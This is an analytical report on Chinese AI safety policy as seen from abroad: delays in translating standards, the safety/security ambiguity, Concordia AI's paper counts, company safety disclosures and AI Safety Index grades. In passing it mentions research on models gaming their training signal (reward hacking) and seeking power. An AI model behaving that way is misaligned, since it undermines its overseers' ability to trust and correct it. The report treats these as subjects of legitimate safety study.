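Conference talks are even less well documented. At an event linked to the Shanghai conference, researchers presented work on "mixture of experts" models, which send each piece of text to a few of their many specialised sub-networks. They claimed on a slide that an operator could switch off or remove the sub-networks that held hazardous capabilities. The podcast's team searched in English and Chinese for a paper on the work and found none. Labenz also had trouble with the live interpretation of panel discussions, and during one he could not tell what the speakers were talking about.

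#### Standards that arrive late

Translators do get to the important safety standards, but can take a long time. The dates below come from CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) and, for the last row, from CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the translation of the finished standard on generative AI services.

| Text | Public in Chinese | CSET's English version | Gap |
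|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 technical document on generative AI services | 29 February 2024 | 4 April 2024 | 5 weeks |
| Draft standard on generative AI services | 17 May 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 6½ months |
| Guidelines for AI standards | 2 July 2024 | 1 October 2025 | 15 months |
| Draft standard on data labelling | 3 April 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 19 months |
| Draft standard on training data | 3 April 2024 | 7 November 2025 | 19 months |
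| Final standard on generative AI services | 30 June 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 11 months |

Gaps like these can reverse a reader's conclusion. TC260's February 2024 document raised long-term risks that the May draft no longer specified. CSET published its translation of the February document in April but didn't publish one of the draft until December. For more than six months, readers who relied on CSET's translations could reasonably think that the newest Chinese text still named the long-term risks.

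The drafts on data labelling and training data were already out of date when they appeared in English, because China had finished both standards about six months earlier, in April 2025. Translators were not solely to blame, because CSET had still seen no public full text of either final standard in December. Ben Murphy, who manages CSET's translations, wrote that the standards body now often holds back the full text of new safety standards for months. In 2026, the English version of a draft rule on AI ethics also came out after China had issued a final trial version, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET*.

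The finished standard on generative AI services has two appendices, which are probably the parts a safety researcher would most want. One lists the main risks in training data and generated content, and the other gives methods for assessing a service. CSET released a full translation almost seven months after the standard took effect, so English readers can find this material if they read past the summary.

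#### Half-read reports

A translator who has found the right document may still miss something by not reading all of it. In the summer of 2025, Ding reviewed CAICT's safety tests and concluded that their scope had shrunk, with much of the attention on hallucinations, the false statements that AI models present as fact. He repeated the point in issue 343 of ChinAI. Eight issues later, ChinAI published a correction saying that Ding had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models, which rated two of 15 models as high risk. He had found these tests in a report and added that he had read only half of it so far.

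Ding deserves credit for correcting himself in public. The episode suggests how easily one specialist's mistake can mislead English readers about a Chinese testing programme. His description, which made the programme seem narrower than it was, stood uncorrected for more than half a year in probably the best-known newsletter in the field.

### One word, two translations

*Anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", is the hardest word for translators. CSET's English translation of the standard on generative AI services refers to "training data safety, model safety, and safety measures", but the same Chinese could be translated as "training data security, model security, and security measures". The first sounds like a demand to keep harmful material out of the model, and the second like a demand to keep thieves and hackers away from it.

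The standard's Chinese drafters used "security" in the English title they gave it. CSET's translators used "safety" in most places, explaining in a note that they consider the text mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, and less about deliberate abuse or sabotage. The same note accompanies CSET's translation of the February 2024 document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

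Staying consistent is hard even within a single translation. CSET's translation of the final standard calls one companion standard "Safety Specifications" and another "Security Specifications", although the Chinese titles of the two drafts end in the same words, *anquan guifan*. Ding instead writes "safety/security", which keeps both meanings but leaves the reader to work out which one applies.

None of these solutions conveys the political meaning. CSET describes the draft standard on training data as covering physical safety and the prevention of disinformation, but also the censorship of text that criticises Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light. Few English readers would think of political speech when they see "safety" or "security" in a title. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are unsafe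 by the standards of freer societies. A better translation could not settle that dispute, because it is about policy. Readers learn more from the risks a clause lists than from whether the translation says "safety" or "security".

#### CnAISDA's two names

CnAISDA's English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name literally means "development and safety research network". The English name puts "safety" before "development", drops "research" and replaces "network" with "association". This makes it sound more like the AI safety institutes of other countries, which suits a body that deals mainly with foreigners. Tsinghua University was still using the English name for a closed-door dialogue in Shanghai in July 2026, described in its *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

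"Network" is more accurate, because the founding members that AI Safety in China lists, such as Peking University and the Beijing Academy of AI, all existed already.

"Development and security" is a standard pair in Chinese policy language, and the generative AI regulation uses it too, so a Chinese reader may hardly notice which word comes first. The English order is more interesting because someone had to change the Chinese order to produce it.

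### Missing background

Some phrases are easy to translate but still mislead. In his Shanghai speech in July 2026, Xi endorsed 开源开放, "open source and openness". The Wall Street Journal and others took this as support for open-source AI models. In ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, Colville points out that the phrase is a political slogan dating from 2017. It seems to cover the sharing of any research or technology that could help China's AI development, and the state news agency used it in March 2026 about the design of AI chips. On this reading, Xi left himself plenty of room to restrict the most capable models later.

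The newspapers did have some grounds for their version. Two days after the speech, Alibaba announced that its next model would be open-source, although its previous one had been closed. Colville himself thought the signal in favour of openness was unmistakable. Companies may still act on the slogan, even though it contains very few commitments about frontier models.

A translator can supply this sort of background in notes, as Sheehan did in an annotated version of the same speech. According to The Scholar's Stage's *Introducing the Center for Strategic Translation*, the centre opens each translation with an essay on how authoritative the document is and what its authors intended, and explains the slogans in a glossary. The founders reasoned that specialists can learn this through years of reading propaganda and Party history, but that the people who make China policy never will. In City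 Journal's *Parsing China*, the centre describes its process for choosing texts as "fairly informal" and usually organised around a topic.

Readers also need to know whose views a source represents. At the end of July 2026 Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who studies AI governance, discussed AI risks in an interview with People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, and the newsletter Pekingnology presented it to English readers. A reader might take Xue's views for government policy after noticing only the newspaper, or for one academic's opinion after noticing only the professorship. The interview is decent evidence of what an expert can say in the Party's paper, but weaker evidence of what any ministry intends to do. The problem is common enough that the Center for Strategic Translation held a panel on it, which it introduced in *Understanding China's Establishment*.

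One line of background can sometimes give English readers the context they need. Ding told his readers that the four people who wrote the CAICT governance report had ties to CAICT and also to an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Institutions' names can need explaining too. CSET's translators found that TC260 has gone by two different full names, and a reader who saw both could easily mistake them for the names of two committees.

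### What have machines changed?

Anyone can now paste a Chinese policy document into an AI model and get readable English within seconds. This helps most with texts that human translators don't choose, such as provincial notices. A model could have translated Tsinghua's announcement of its safety hub just as quickly, but no one abroad knew the announcement existed.

The most visible errors are in names. Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024), an English news item from a university institute, describes a "Beijing AI Security International Dialogue" that the "Institute of Wisdom" initiated. Most English readers know these meetings as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS, the name used in Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

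The "Institute of Wisdom" is almost certainly the Beijing Academy of AI. The academy's Chinese name contains the character for wisdom, and a Chinese page from Tsinghua AIR lists Zhang Hongjiang as an adviser to the academy. The English item describes Zhang as chair of an advisory committee at the "Institute of Wisdom". The item reads like machine translation, but it isn't labelled as such, and a hurried person could have written it. An English search for the usual name of the meeting or its host would miss it. The item dates from March 2024, and a current model would probably recognise both names.

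Translation errors are harder to catch when the English is fluent. A model translating *anquan* must choose between "safety" and "security" each time, and it usually doesn't flag the choice unless asked. Chinese standards use 应 for requirements and 宜 for recommendations, so a translation that uses "should" for both makes requirements look like recommendations.

An accurate translation also passes on errors in the original. The CAICT report that Ding translated included a story about DeepSeek tricking ChatGPT in a game of Chinese chess. Ding suspected that the game was ordinary chess and told his readers so. A model told only to translate would have had good reason to translate the sentence as written.

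Digests compiled by AI are selective too, because software can read far more than a person but only what it can find and open. Labenz had asked Anthropic's model Claude about the Tsinghua launch, and it found no English reports either. When the podcast's team tried to load the CAC's filing site, the connection failed, apparently because the site blocks automated or foreign visitors. The show notes mention the failure, but a digest that skipped the site without saying so would look complete to its readers.

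Errors in names can appear before translation starts. The podcast's English transcript turns the UK AI Security Institute into "UKAC" and METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, into "METER". A program that summarised the transcript might well lose both names.

These weaknesses would matter less if more people in AI policy could read the originals. The Safe AI Forum warns that people who discuss international coordination often have an incomplete or outdated picture of what is happening in China. It does not say how many of them read Chinese.

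The older field of Chinese legal studies suggests that translators would still be needed even if more outside observers read Chinese. China Law & Policy's *Do We Still Need to Translate China's Laws?* (2015) reported that the number of foreign scholars of Chinese law who spoke the language had risen dramatically within a decade. Daum, who was then running China Law Translate with volunteers, still thought translations were needed more than ever.

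## How does Concordia AI measure AI safety in China, and how far can its counts be trusted?

Concordia AI tracks whether Chinese researchers are doing more safety work by counting their safety papers. Its count rose from about 6 papers a month in mid-2023 to 57 in April 2026. The increase is probably real, though the counting rules may account for part of it. Readers can learn little from the count about what Chinese companies do with the papers.

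### The organisation and its publications

Concordia AI, whose chief executive is Brian Tse, called itself the only social enterprise in China devoted to AI safety and governance in the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*. It advises on AI governance inside China, promotes international cooperation, and tries to build up the same technical safety research in China that it counts.

The first edition came out in October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit, where Tse shared it with other participants. Concordia then briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution. The second edition, from May 2024, is a set of 107 slides that explains the counting method in some detail. Another followed in 2025, and Concordia AI released the latest on 14 July 2026 with an interactive website.

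The slides draw on several running databases. One lists Chinese safety papers and the groups that write them, and another lists governance documents. A third covers unofficial meetings between Chinese and Western experts, known as Track 2 dialogues, or Track 1.5 if officials also take part. By May 2024 it listed eight such dialogues on AI since 2022, only two of them mainly about frontier AI safety.

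Concordia can be careful with thin evidence. The 2024 edition reports a poll by The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, in which 63% of respondents agreed that further AI development might lead to loss of control. It adds that more than two-thirds of respondents were under 35 and that nobody knows how those polled interpreted "loss of control". The slides also attach a warning, marked by an asterisk, to the word "seem" in their summary of what the Chinese public "seem" to think.

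Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, began as a fortnightly and had a little over 700 subscribers in May 2024. Concordia covered January to March 2025 in a single late issue because its staff had been busy with the AI summit in France and other research. Those months were eventful in China and included the founding of CnAISDA. Someone abroad who judged Chinese activity by the flow of English news would have seen a lull that was caused by Concordia's workload. By the autumn of 2026, the newsletter was again appearing about every two weeks.

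### How a paper gets into the count

For the 2024 edition, Concordia included papers that appeared between April 2023 and May 2024 and met four conditions.

1. Chinese authors had made a substantial contribution to it.
2. It studied a frontier model. Concordia drew the line between GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, which was too weak to qualify, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which were strong enough. A narrower system could also qualify if it had dangerous capabilities, as a model for bioengineering might.
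3. Its subject fitted one of Concordia's categories. These are alignment (making AI systems behave in ways that benefit society), robustness (how well a model stands up to attacks and other disturbances), systemic safety (wider problems such as cyberattacks, deepfakes and scientific misuse) and monitoring. The last includes both tests for dangerous capabilities and interpretability, which is the study of what goes on inside a model.
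4. It was public, either as a published paper or as a preprint, a version posted online before any journal or conference has accepted it.

Judging by the monthly averages, the database held about 130 papers at that point. One person could check a list that long in a few days, which is an advantage of Concordia's approach over an expert's general impression.

The first condition leaves room for judgement. The groups that Concordia named in 2024 included ByteDance's responsible AI team and Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company. But Concordia left ByteDance off its map of Chinese safety research because the people who had done the work were in the United States. Naming both groups is defensible, since a Chinese company pays for the ByteDance team and Microsoft Research Asia does much of its work in Beijing. But someone who wants to know what Chinese institutions produce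 might well leave out one or both.

In the second condition, "frontier" describes the model studied, and the risk may be quite ordinary. The notable papers in the 2024 edition include two on watermarking text written by language models, and a set of tests from Shanghai AI Laboratory that checks partly for Chinese values such as harmony. The same pages describe another set of tests from the laboratory, with more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and the management of critical infrastructure. A group at Tianjin University tested models for power-seeking. Each of these papers would add one to the monthly figure, so the number of papers on frontier AI risk itself must be smaller than that figure, but we can't tell from it by how much.

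A reader could estimate the share of papers on frontier AI risk by checking a random sample from the database. If 20 of 50 sampled papers dealt with severe harm, the estimate would be 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. In a month with 57 papers, that would mean about 23 on frontier AI risk, and plausibly anywhere from 15 to 31.

#### Small models and a line that ages

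Concordia leaves out work on small models, and this rule partly shapes some of its findings. In 2024 it found that Chinese researchers did relatively little interpretability work on frontier models. About twenty slides later, it explained that this was partly because much of the Chinese work on interpretability uses smaller models. A reader who misses the later slide could easily conclude that Chinese scientists neglect interpretability.

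Concordia chose the rule to get a clearly defined set of papers, and admitted that it excluded many relevant ones. But the rule's threshold is fixed, so more models pass it every year. GPT-3.5 was still a reasonable threshold in May 2024, but by 2026 almost any language model researchers would study is stronger. Suppose a university department writes ten safety papers a month from 2023 to 2026, and the number about large models rises from two to eight. Its contribution to Concordia's count quadruples, although it does no more safety research than before.

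Concordia may have raised the threshold since 2024. If so, the later figures are too low to compare directly with the earlier ones, and the real growth was faster than it looks.

### How a group gets on the list

Concordia also calls a research group "key" if one of its researchers has been an anchor author on at least three papers in the database. Anchor authors are the last two or three authors listed on a paper, who Concordia assumes guided the work. Machine learning papers usually do list those people last, but the assumption fails for papers that list their authors alphabetically.

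This rule favours groups with one dominant senior figure. A laboratory qualifies if its professor is named last on three papers, but a company team with eight papers does not qualify if four senior people each guided two of them. The rule probably works against company teams, where leadership may be more spread out than in a professor's laboratory, but that is a guess.

The list shrank in 2024 while research was growing. The October 2023 edition had named 13 groups and the May 2024 edition named 11, because Concordia had set a much higher bar. *The State of AI Safety in China* gives enough detail to retrace the change:

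- Concordia dropped five groups that had published too little relevant work since 2023, which left eight.
- It merged two Tsinghua groups, because the same professor led the relevant work in both. That left seven.
- It added four, including ByteDance's team and another Tsinghua laboratory, which brought the total to 11.

Over roughly the same period, the average number of papers per month rose from 6 to nearly 15. Someone who compared only the two lists would have concluded that the field was shrinking.

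By July 2026 the list had grown to 28 groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). If Concordia kept the three-paper rule, some of the 17 added groups may have existed all along and qualified simply by writing more. The yearly number of papers had risen more than fourfold since the 2024 edition, while the number of groups had risen about two and a half times. The extra papers therefore seem to come partly from groups new to the list and partly from higher output per group, unless Concordia changed the rule again.

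### What does the rise from 6 to 57 amount to?

The four published figures are slightly different kinds of number. The last column below gives each increase as a yearly rate, measured between the midpoints of the periods.

| Period | Papers a month | Kind of figure | Growth since the previous figure, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 | Seven-month average | – |
| About November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 | Six-month average | 5.4 times |
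| June 2025 | Around 36 | Monthly count | 1.9 times |
| April 2026 | 57 | Monthly count | 1.7 times |

The first two figures come from Concordia's own slides. The last two come from EconoTimes, a news site that attributes them to the July 2026 report. The EconoTimes reporter published another article, about an Apple event, twelve minutes later, so the piece may not rest on a long study of the database. Anyone quoting 36 or 57 should first check them on Concordia's companion website.

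If the numbers are right, the two best comparisons are from 6 to 15 and from 36 to 57, because each pair comes from a single edition and Concordia presumably applied the same rules to both figures. The 15 and the 36 come from different editions, so a change in the rules could have made the increase between them larger or smaller.

A comparison of single months is also fairly noisy. Researchers rush to finish papers before conference deadlines, and April and June fall at different points in that calendar. Even without deadlines, if papers appeared at random around a steady average, two months of this size would typically differ by about ten papers (the square root of 36 + 57). The actual difference is 21, so growth is the most likely explanation, but the underlying increase over those ten months could have been anywhere from about 4% to 140%. An average over several months, like the one Concordia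 gave in 2024, would narrow that range a lot.

#### Growth compared with what?

From mid-2023 to April 2026 the count multiplied by 9.5 in 33 months, or by about 2.3 a year. Whether Chinese researchers came to care more about safety depends on how fast everything else grew. Suppose, to have round numbers, that Chinese groups published 600 papers a month on large models in mid-2023. The 6 safety papers would then have been 1% of the total. The share in April 2026 would depend on the growth of the total:

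| All large-model papers | Monthly total in April 2026 | Safety papers as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Grew 30% a year | about 1,230 | 4.6% |
| Doubled every year | about 4,040 | 1.4% |
| Tripled every year | about 12,300 | 0.5% |

The 600 is invented, but whatever the real number is, safety's share rose if the total grew by less than about 2.3 times a year and fell if it grew faster.

Safety's share of all Chinese AI research has almost certainly grown, because the field as a whole can hardly have more than doubled every year for nearly three years. Its share of research on large language models may have risen or fallen, because that research expanded extremely fast after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. The second comparison is fairer, since Concordia counts only papers on large models and a few dangerous specialised systems.

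The same reasoning applies to China's share of the world's safety research. If researchers worldwide had published 60 comparable safety papers a month in mid-2023 and 570 in April 2026, China's share would have been 10% at both dates. The steep rise in the Chinese count would then reflect growth in safety research everywhere.

Researchers may also have changed how they label their work. The 2024 edition reported that China's main public funder of basic science was taking applications for its first projects on "value alignment". The sums were modest. One call was worth 3 million yuan (about $400,000), and two of its six research topics concerned safety. But a researcher who already worked on making chatbots follow instructions would now have a reason to call that work alignment. Such relabeling would add papers to the database with little change in what researchers study.

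The count is still useful. It would take a lot of relabelling and migration from small models to produce all of a tenfold rise. The rise is good evidence that many more Chinese researchers now write about the safety of large models, but fairly weak evidence that safety has become a higher priority relative to their other work.

### What the counts leave out

Concordia says it leaves out autonomous weapons, because it covers only non-military risks, and most of what English speakers call AI security, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft. It does include security topics that overlap with safety, including the use of AI for cyberattacks. For a foreign reader, leaving out weapons is probably the more serious limit, because a government could sponsor a lot of civilian safety research and still take large risks with weapons, which the reports are not meant to assess.

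Concordia puts less stress on the fact that a database of papers can contain only what researchers publish. The count includes a student's preprint even if nobody has read it, but leaves out a company's internal memo about a dangerous flaw.

#### Quality

In 2024 Concordia used researchers' past honours as a proxy for the quality of their work. It checked whether each group's anchor authors had received a best-paper award or nomination at one of nine leading conferences, or appeared in a Stanford ranking of the most-cited 2% of scientists in their field. Eight of the 11 groups had at least one anchor author who met either criterion. Concordia inferred from this that their future safety research was likely to be good.

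The inference is weak because the awards could have been for work on any subject, the researchers reported them themselves, and the citation data stopped at the end of 2022, before most of these researchers had written much about the safety of large models. An excellent specialist in machine translation may write a mediocre paper on deception. Concordia does call the measures incomplete and lagging in its slides, and it encourages readers to judge the papers for themselves. It would be more informative to know how often other safety researchers build on the papers, or whether anyone has reproduced the results.

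#### Use by companies

Most of the groups are at universities, and the monthly count can't show whether a developer has adopted any of their methods. In the 2024 edition, Concordia described corporate ethics and governance practice as largely a black box. It also reported a claim by an executive at Ant Group, the financial technology company, that nearly 20% of the company's large-model technical staff worked on ethics, and noted that outsiders could not verify it.

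*RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026), published in November 2026, gives a very different number. It estimates that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. If that held for all nine of the large developers, the total would be 45 to 90. The estimate is rough. CMLKevin and Sun run a Chinese AI safety community and are seeking money to place their own staff inside companies, so they gain if the companies look understaffed. They also teach courses that company employees attend, which gives them some basis for the estimate.

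Their estimate and Concordia's count could both be right if universities produce dozens of papers a month while each company employs a handful of safety staff. That would also fit the finding, relayed by China Economic Review, that Chinese developers publish safety results for under 4% of their models.

The count also doesn't show how secure the researchers' funding is. In an October 2026 essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, cited by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". The available figures neither confirm nor refute this. Charitable donations for scientific research in China were an estimated 14.6 billion yuan in 2023, but the estimate has no separate figure for AI safety. If Corvino is right, the field depends heavily on universities and state-backed laboratories, and a change in official priorities could shrink it quickly.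 The paper count would reflect this only some months later, after work already under way had been published.

### Access and a stake

Concordia knows more about Chinese AI safety than almost any foreign observer because it takes part in the work. It co-wrote Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework for managing frontier AI risk. In 2025 it ran a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, an event it also covered in its *Special Edition*. Its 2026 forum there featured Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. It also organised what it calls China's first fellowship programme in AI safety and alignment, and some of the fellows may well have since written papers that Concordia now counts.

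These ties matter when Concordia assesses its partners. According to EconoTimes, Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one in ten of the papers. The lab probably is a major contributor to the field, and anyone can check the authors' names. Other judgements are harder to check. In the 2024 edition, Concordia wrote that one committee of a government-backed industry alliance had been the alliance's most active body on frontier safety. Near the end of the same slides, Concordia mentions that it had been chosen as deputy chief expert of the alliance's "AI Safety Governance Committee", which appears to be the same committee under a slightly different English name. The praise may be deserved, but the two slides are almost thirty pages apart, and few readers would connect them.

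Concordia states that it is independent and that no government or political group funds it. It also discloses consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and says that none of these arrangements were related to the report. This is more than many think tanks disclose, but Concordia names no clients or amounts, so a reader can't tell whether a company discussed in the report was also paying Concordia. An organisation of this kind may have few other sources of funding. Corvino argues that Chinese philanthropy for such work is scarce, and foreign nonprofits have to register an office in China or go through a Chinese partner before they can fund activities there.

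Most of these incentives favour reporting growth. A rising count suggests that Concordia's efforts to build the field are working, and it supports the case for international cooperation, which Concordia also promotes. Readers can reasonably expect a slight lean towards good news, perhaps more in the choice of headlines than in the numbers.

#### Critics and counter-evidence

China Media Project has raised a broader concern about Chinese AI safety work. It supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns that the Communist Party's goals for AI seriously constrain individual companies and scientists. On this view, a few hundred sincere papers by professors are weak evidence of what would happen if safety conflicted with something the Party wanted. The same constraints presumably apply to Concordia, which works in Beijing and needs officials' goodwill to keep advising on policy.

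Concordia's slides partly address both worries, because they include criticisms that an organisation that only wanted to make China look good would have left out. In 2024 it wrote that China's top leaders were promoting both faster development and stronger safety, but with no apparent focus on frontier AI safety. It found that DeepSeek's paper on a new model discussed no safety benchmarks, and that the developer Zhipu (now Z.ai) had announced work on aligning very advanced AI but published no research on it. It also pointed out that Shanghai AI Laboratory claimed to have reduced reward hacking, in which a model games its training signal, without explaining how it measured success.

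Concordia AI's later output is not especially flattering either. In May 2026 it headlined a report from its own model-testing programme with the finding that safety against loss of control was stagnating. One issue of AI Safety in China led partly with CAICT's unfavourable results for Chinese coding models.

Most of this criticism is aimed at companies. Concordia criticizes the government less often and more mildly, perhaps out of self-restraint, or perhaps because it thinks better of the regulators than of the developers. One way to look for bias would be to compare what Concordia wrote about Shanghai AI Laboratory in May 2024 with what it wrote after the two had produced a risk framework together. If Concordia stopped making pointed remarks while the laboratory's reports stayed just as vague, the partnership would be a likely reason.

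#### The briefing at OpenAI

In October 2026, a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) relays the story from Politico. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted.

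Ng said the American researchers especially wanted to know whether China would consider slowing its most advanced AI work if the United States agreed to do the same, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers take the risks. The paper count doesn't help with the first question, and it helps with the second only for researchers. For the rest, Concordia's staff have to rely on official texts and on what people in Beijing and Shanghai tell them. Their judgement may well be better than that of anyone else in the room, but their listeners can't check it against a list of entries, as they can with the paper count.

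## What do Chinese AI companies disclose about safety, and what does their silence mean?

Chinese companies publish very little about the safety of their models, though such disclosures are the most direct public evidence of how seriously they take the risks of advanced AI. SemiAnalysis reviewed releases by nine leading developers and found no safety disclosure for about 95% of the models.

### The count of 857 models

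SemiAnalysis published the count in its newsletter as part of an argument that Beijing will not slow the development of frontier models. Most readers probably saw it through Reuters or a shorter summary such as China Economic Review's, which gives the main totals. SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), an article on a Russian cybersecurity news site, adds details about timing and content.

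| | Models | Share of all releases |
|---|---|---|
| Released from 2021 to 15 September 2026 | 857 | 100% |
| Published safety result that matches the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| – available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| – published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The figures don't quite add up. The nine early results and 16 late ones make 25, so six of the 31 have no date. Another 13 releases are in neither the 31 nor the 813. Perhaps their developers wrote something about safety but gave no result for a specific model. Counting all 13 as disclosures would raise the share only to 5.1%.

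A company counted as disclosing safety information only if it published a concrete result for a particular version of its model. The result had to cover harmful answers, attempts to get round the model's restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general promise to take safety seriously didn't qualify. This standard is strict but sensible, because users need to know about the version they are running.

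When results came late, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. A six-week delay matters more for open-weight models, since people can download copies on the first day. Of the nine launch documents, only four covered the model's behaviour, and only three covered its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. So only three of 857 releases, or about 0.35%, came with public evidence on those two dangers. SecurityLab says GLM-5.3, a 2026 model from Z.ai, came closest to a proper assessment.

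SecurityLab also calls reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the most noticeable gap, because 93% of them have no published results. But the share for all releases is slightly higher, at 94.9%.

Neither article explains how the researchers searched, and a search in English could easily miss a WeChat post or an appendix in Chinese. Neither gives a matching count for American developers, who also release small and specialised models, some of which might do badly in the same search. The 3.6% figure alone therefore can't show that Chinese companies are more secretive than American ones.

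The figure is also low because it covers a long period, and few developers anywhere published safety results in 2021. But the long period can't explain most of the low figure. Even if 400 of the releases had come out before 2024, all without results, the rate for the remaining 457 would be only 6.8%.

### Five companies in ten, or one model in 28?

A figure more favorable to Chinese developers is that about five of ten leading companies publish some safety evaluations. Without a list of the ten companies and a definition of "some", nobody can check it, so it deserves less weight than the SemiAnalysis count. It could well be true, though, and the two figures don't conflict.

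The nine developers in the SemiAnalysis count released about 95 models each. If five of them published all 31 results and the other four published none, more than half of the companies would publish some evaluations. But only 3.6% of all releases would have a published evaluation, and only about 6.5% of the releases from those five.

Ninety-five models in under six years is about one every three weeks, which makes sense only if the count includes minor variants. Developers often release a model in several sizes, in a raw version and a version trained for conversation, and in compressed copies for smaller computers. If a company tests the largest of eight variants and publishes the result, the count may include one disclosure and seven omissions. If families of variants had eight members on average, the 857 releases would form about 107 families, and if the 31 results all came from different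 families, 29% of families would have a published result.

How much a missing test result matters depends on what the test measures. If the largest model in a family can't help someone build a biological weapon, the smaller ones probably can't either, so one good test of the largest may be enough. But a chat model's good score on refusing harmful requests is almost no evidence about its base model, which usually lacks the training that produces those refusals.

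### Three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies, including American ones. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators range from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts grade the domains, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the institute averages their grades.

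The July 2026 edition covers nine companies, three of them Chinese. The table compares those three with Anthropic, which has the highest overall score, and the French developer Mistral, which has the lowest.

| | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (score out of 4.3) | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) | F (0.33) |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ | F |
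| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ | D- |

Z.ai and DeepSeek had both received a D in the previous edition, while Alibaba Cloud stayed at D-. The American company xAI also failed, scoring between Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The Chinese companies are therefore well behind the three American leaders, but not behind every Western developer.

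#### What do the grades measure?

The grades depend mainly on public sources, such as technical reports, policies, blog posts and interviews. The institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to distinguish poor disclosure from poor risk management. If Alibaba Cloud began testing whether each of its models could help someone make biological weapons, but kept the results to itself, its grade for risk assessment would stay at F.

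The domain grades fit this explanation. All three Chinese companies did best in "current harms," which relies partly on benchmarks that outsiders can run without the developer's help. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C- there, ahead of Meta's D-. All three Chinese companies failed in risk assessment, where evidence has to come largely from the developer.

The experts had little to grade for DeepSeek and Alibaba. The evidence sheets they received summarise long lists of tests on biology and cyberattacks for the main models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For DeepSeek's V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, the entries on both subjects are "Not Mentioned", as they are for Mistral's model. This is better evidence than the SemiAnalysis count of a disclosure gap between Chinese companies and the American leaders, because it compares main models with main models.

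Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark of whether AI can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. In its entry for GLM-5, the institute did not count this as risk assessment, because Z.ai had presented the score as a measure of ability. A company can evidently run a test that bears on danger and publish the score without saying whether it considers the danger acceptable.

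The institute also emailed the companies a 35-question survey in April 2026 to fill gaps in the public record. Z.ai answered, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, but it seems to have added little to Z.ai's score, which was 0.01 points higher than Alibaba Cloud's.

Scores on some other indicators also depend on engagement with foreign institutions. Companies earn marks for reporting to a process set up by the G7, to which China does not belong, and for signing the European Union's code of practice for AI. A Chinese company could lose marks on both and still test its models carefully.

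#### Credit for obeying the law

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) tries to account for Chinese regulation by giving its experts a summary of the rules in each domain. The experts commended Chinese companies for practices that domestic regulation requires, including content labels and incident reports. On some indicators, these rules gave Chinese companies a stronger baseline than Western companies had.

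The 2026 edition is less generous, attributing the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely to the regulatory environment rather than to their own leadership on safety. It calls complete deference to government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. It repeats these criticisms word for word for each company, although the experts credited Z.ai with some safety research of its own and praised Alibaba Cloud for disclosing its models' tendencies to misbehave. The panel probably had too little material to be more specific.

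Whether a safety grade should give companies credit for obeying the law depends on what the grade is for. If it is meant to show how safe a product is, a label that the law requires should count, since it works as well as a voluntary one. But that label is little help in judging what a company would do about a danger that no rule covers.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its experts share that concern. This may explain why no company got more than a C+. It is less likely to explain how the companies ranked, since the experts applied the same worries to all nine. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Yi Zeng, one of the seven experts and the head of an AI safety institute in Beijing, graded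 the Chinese companies differently.

### What did the companies promise?

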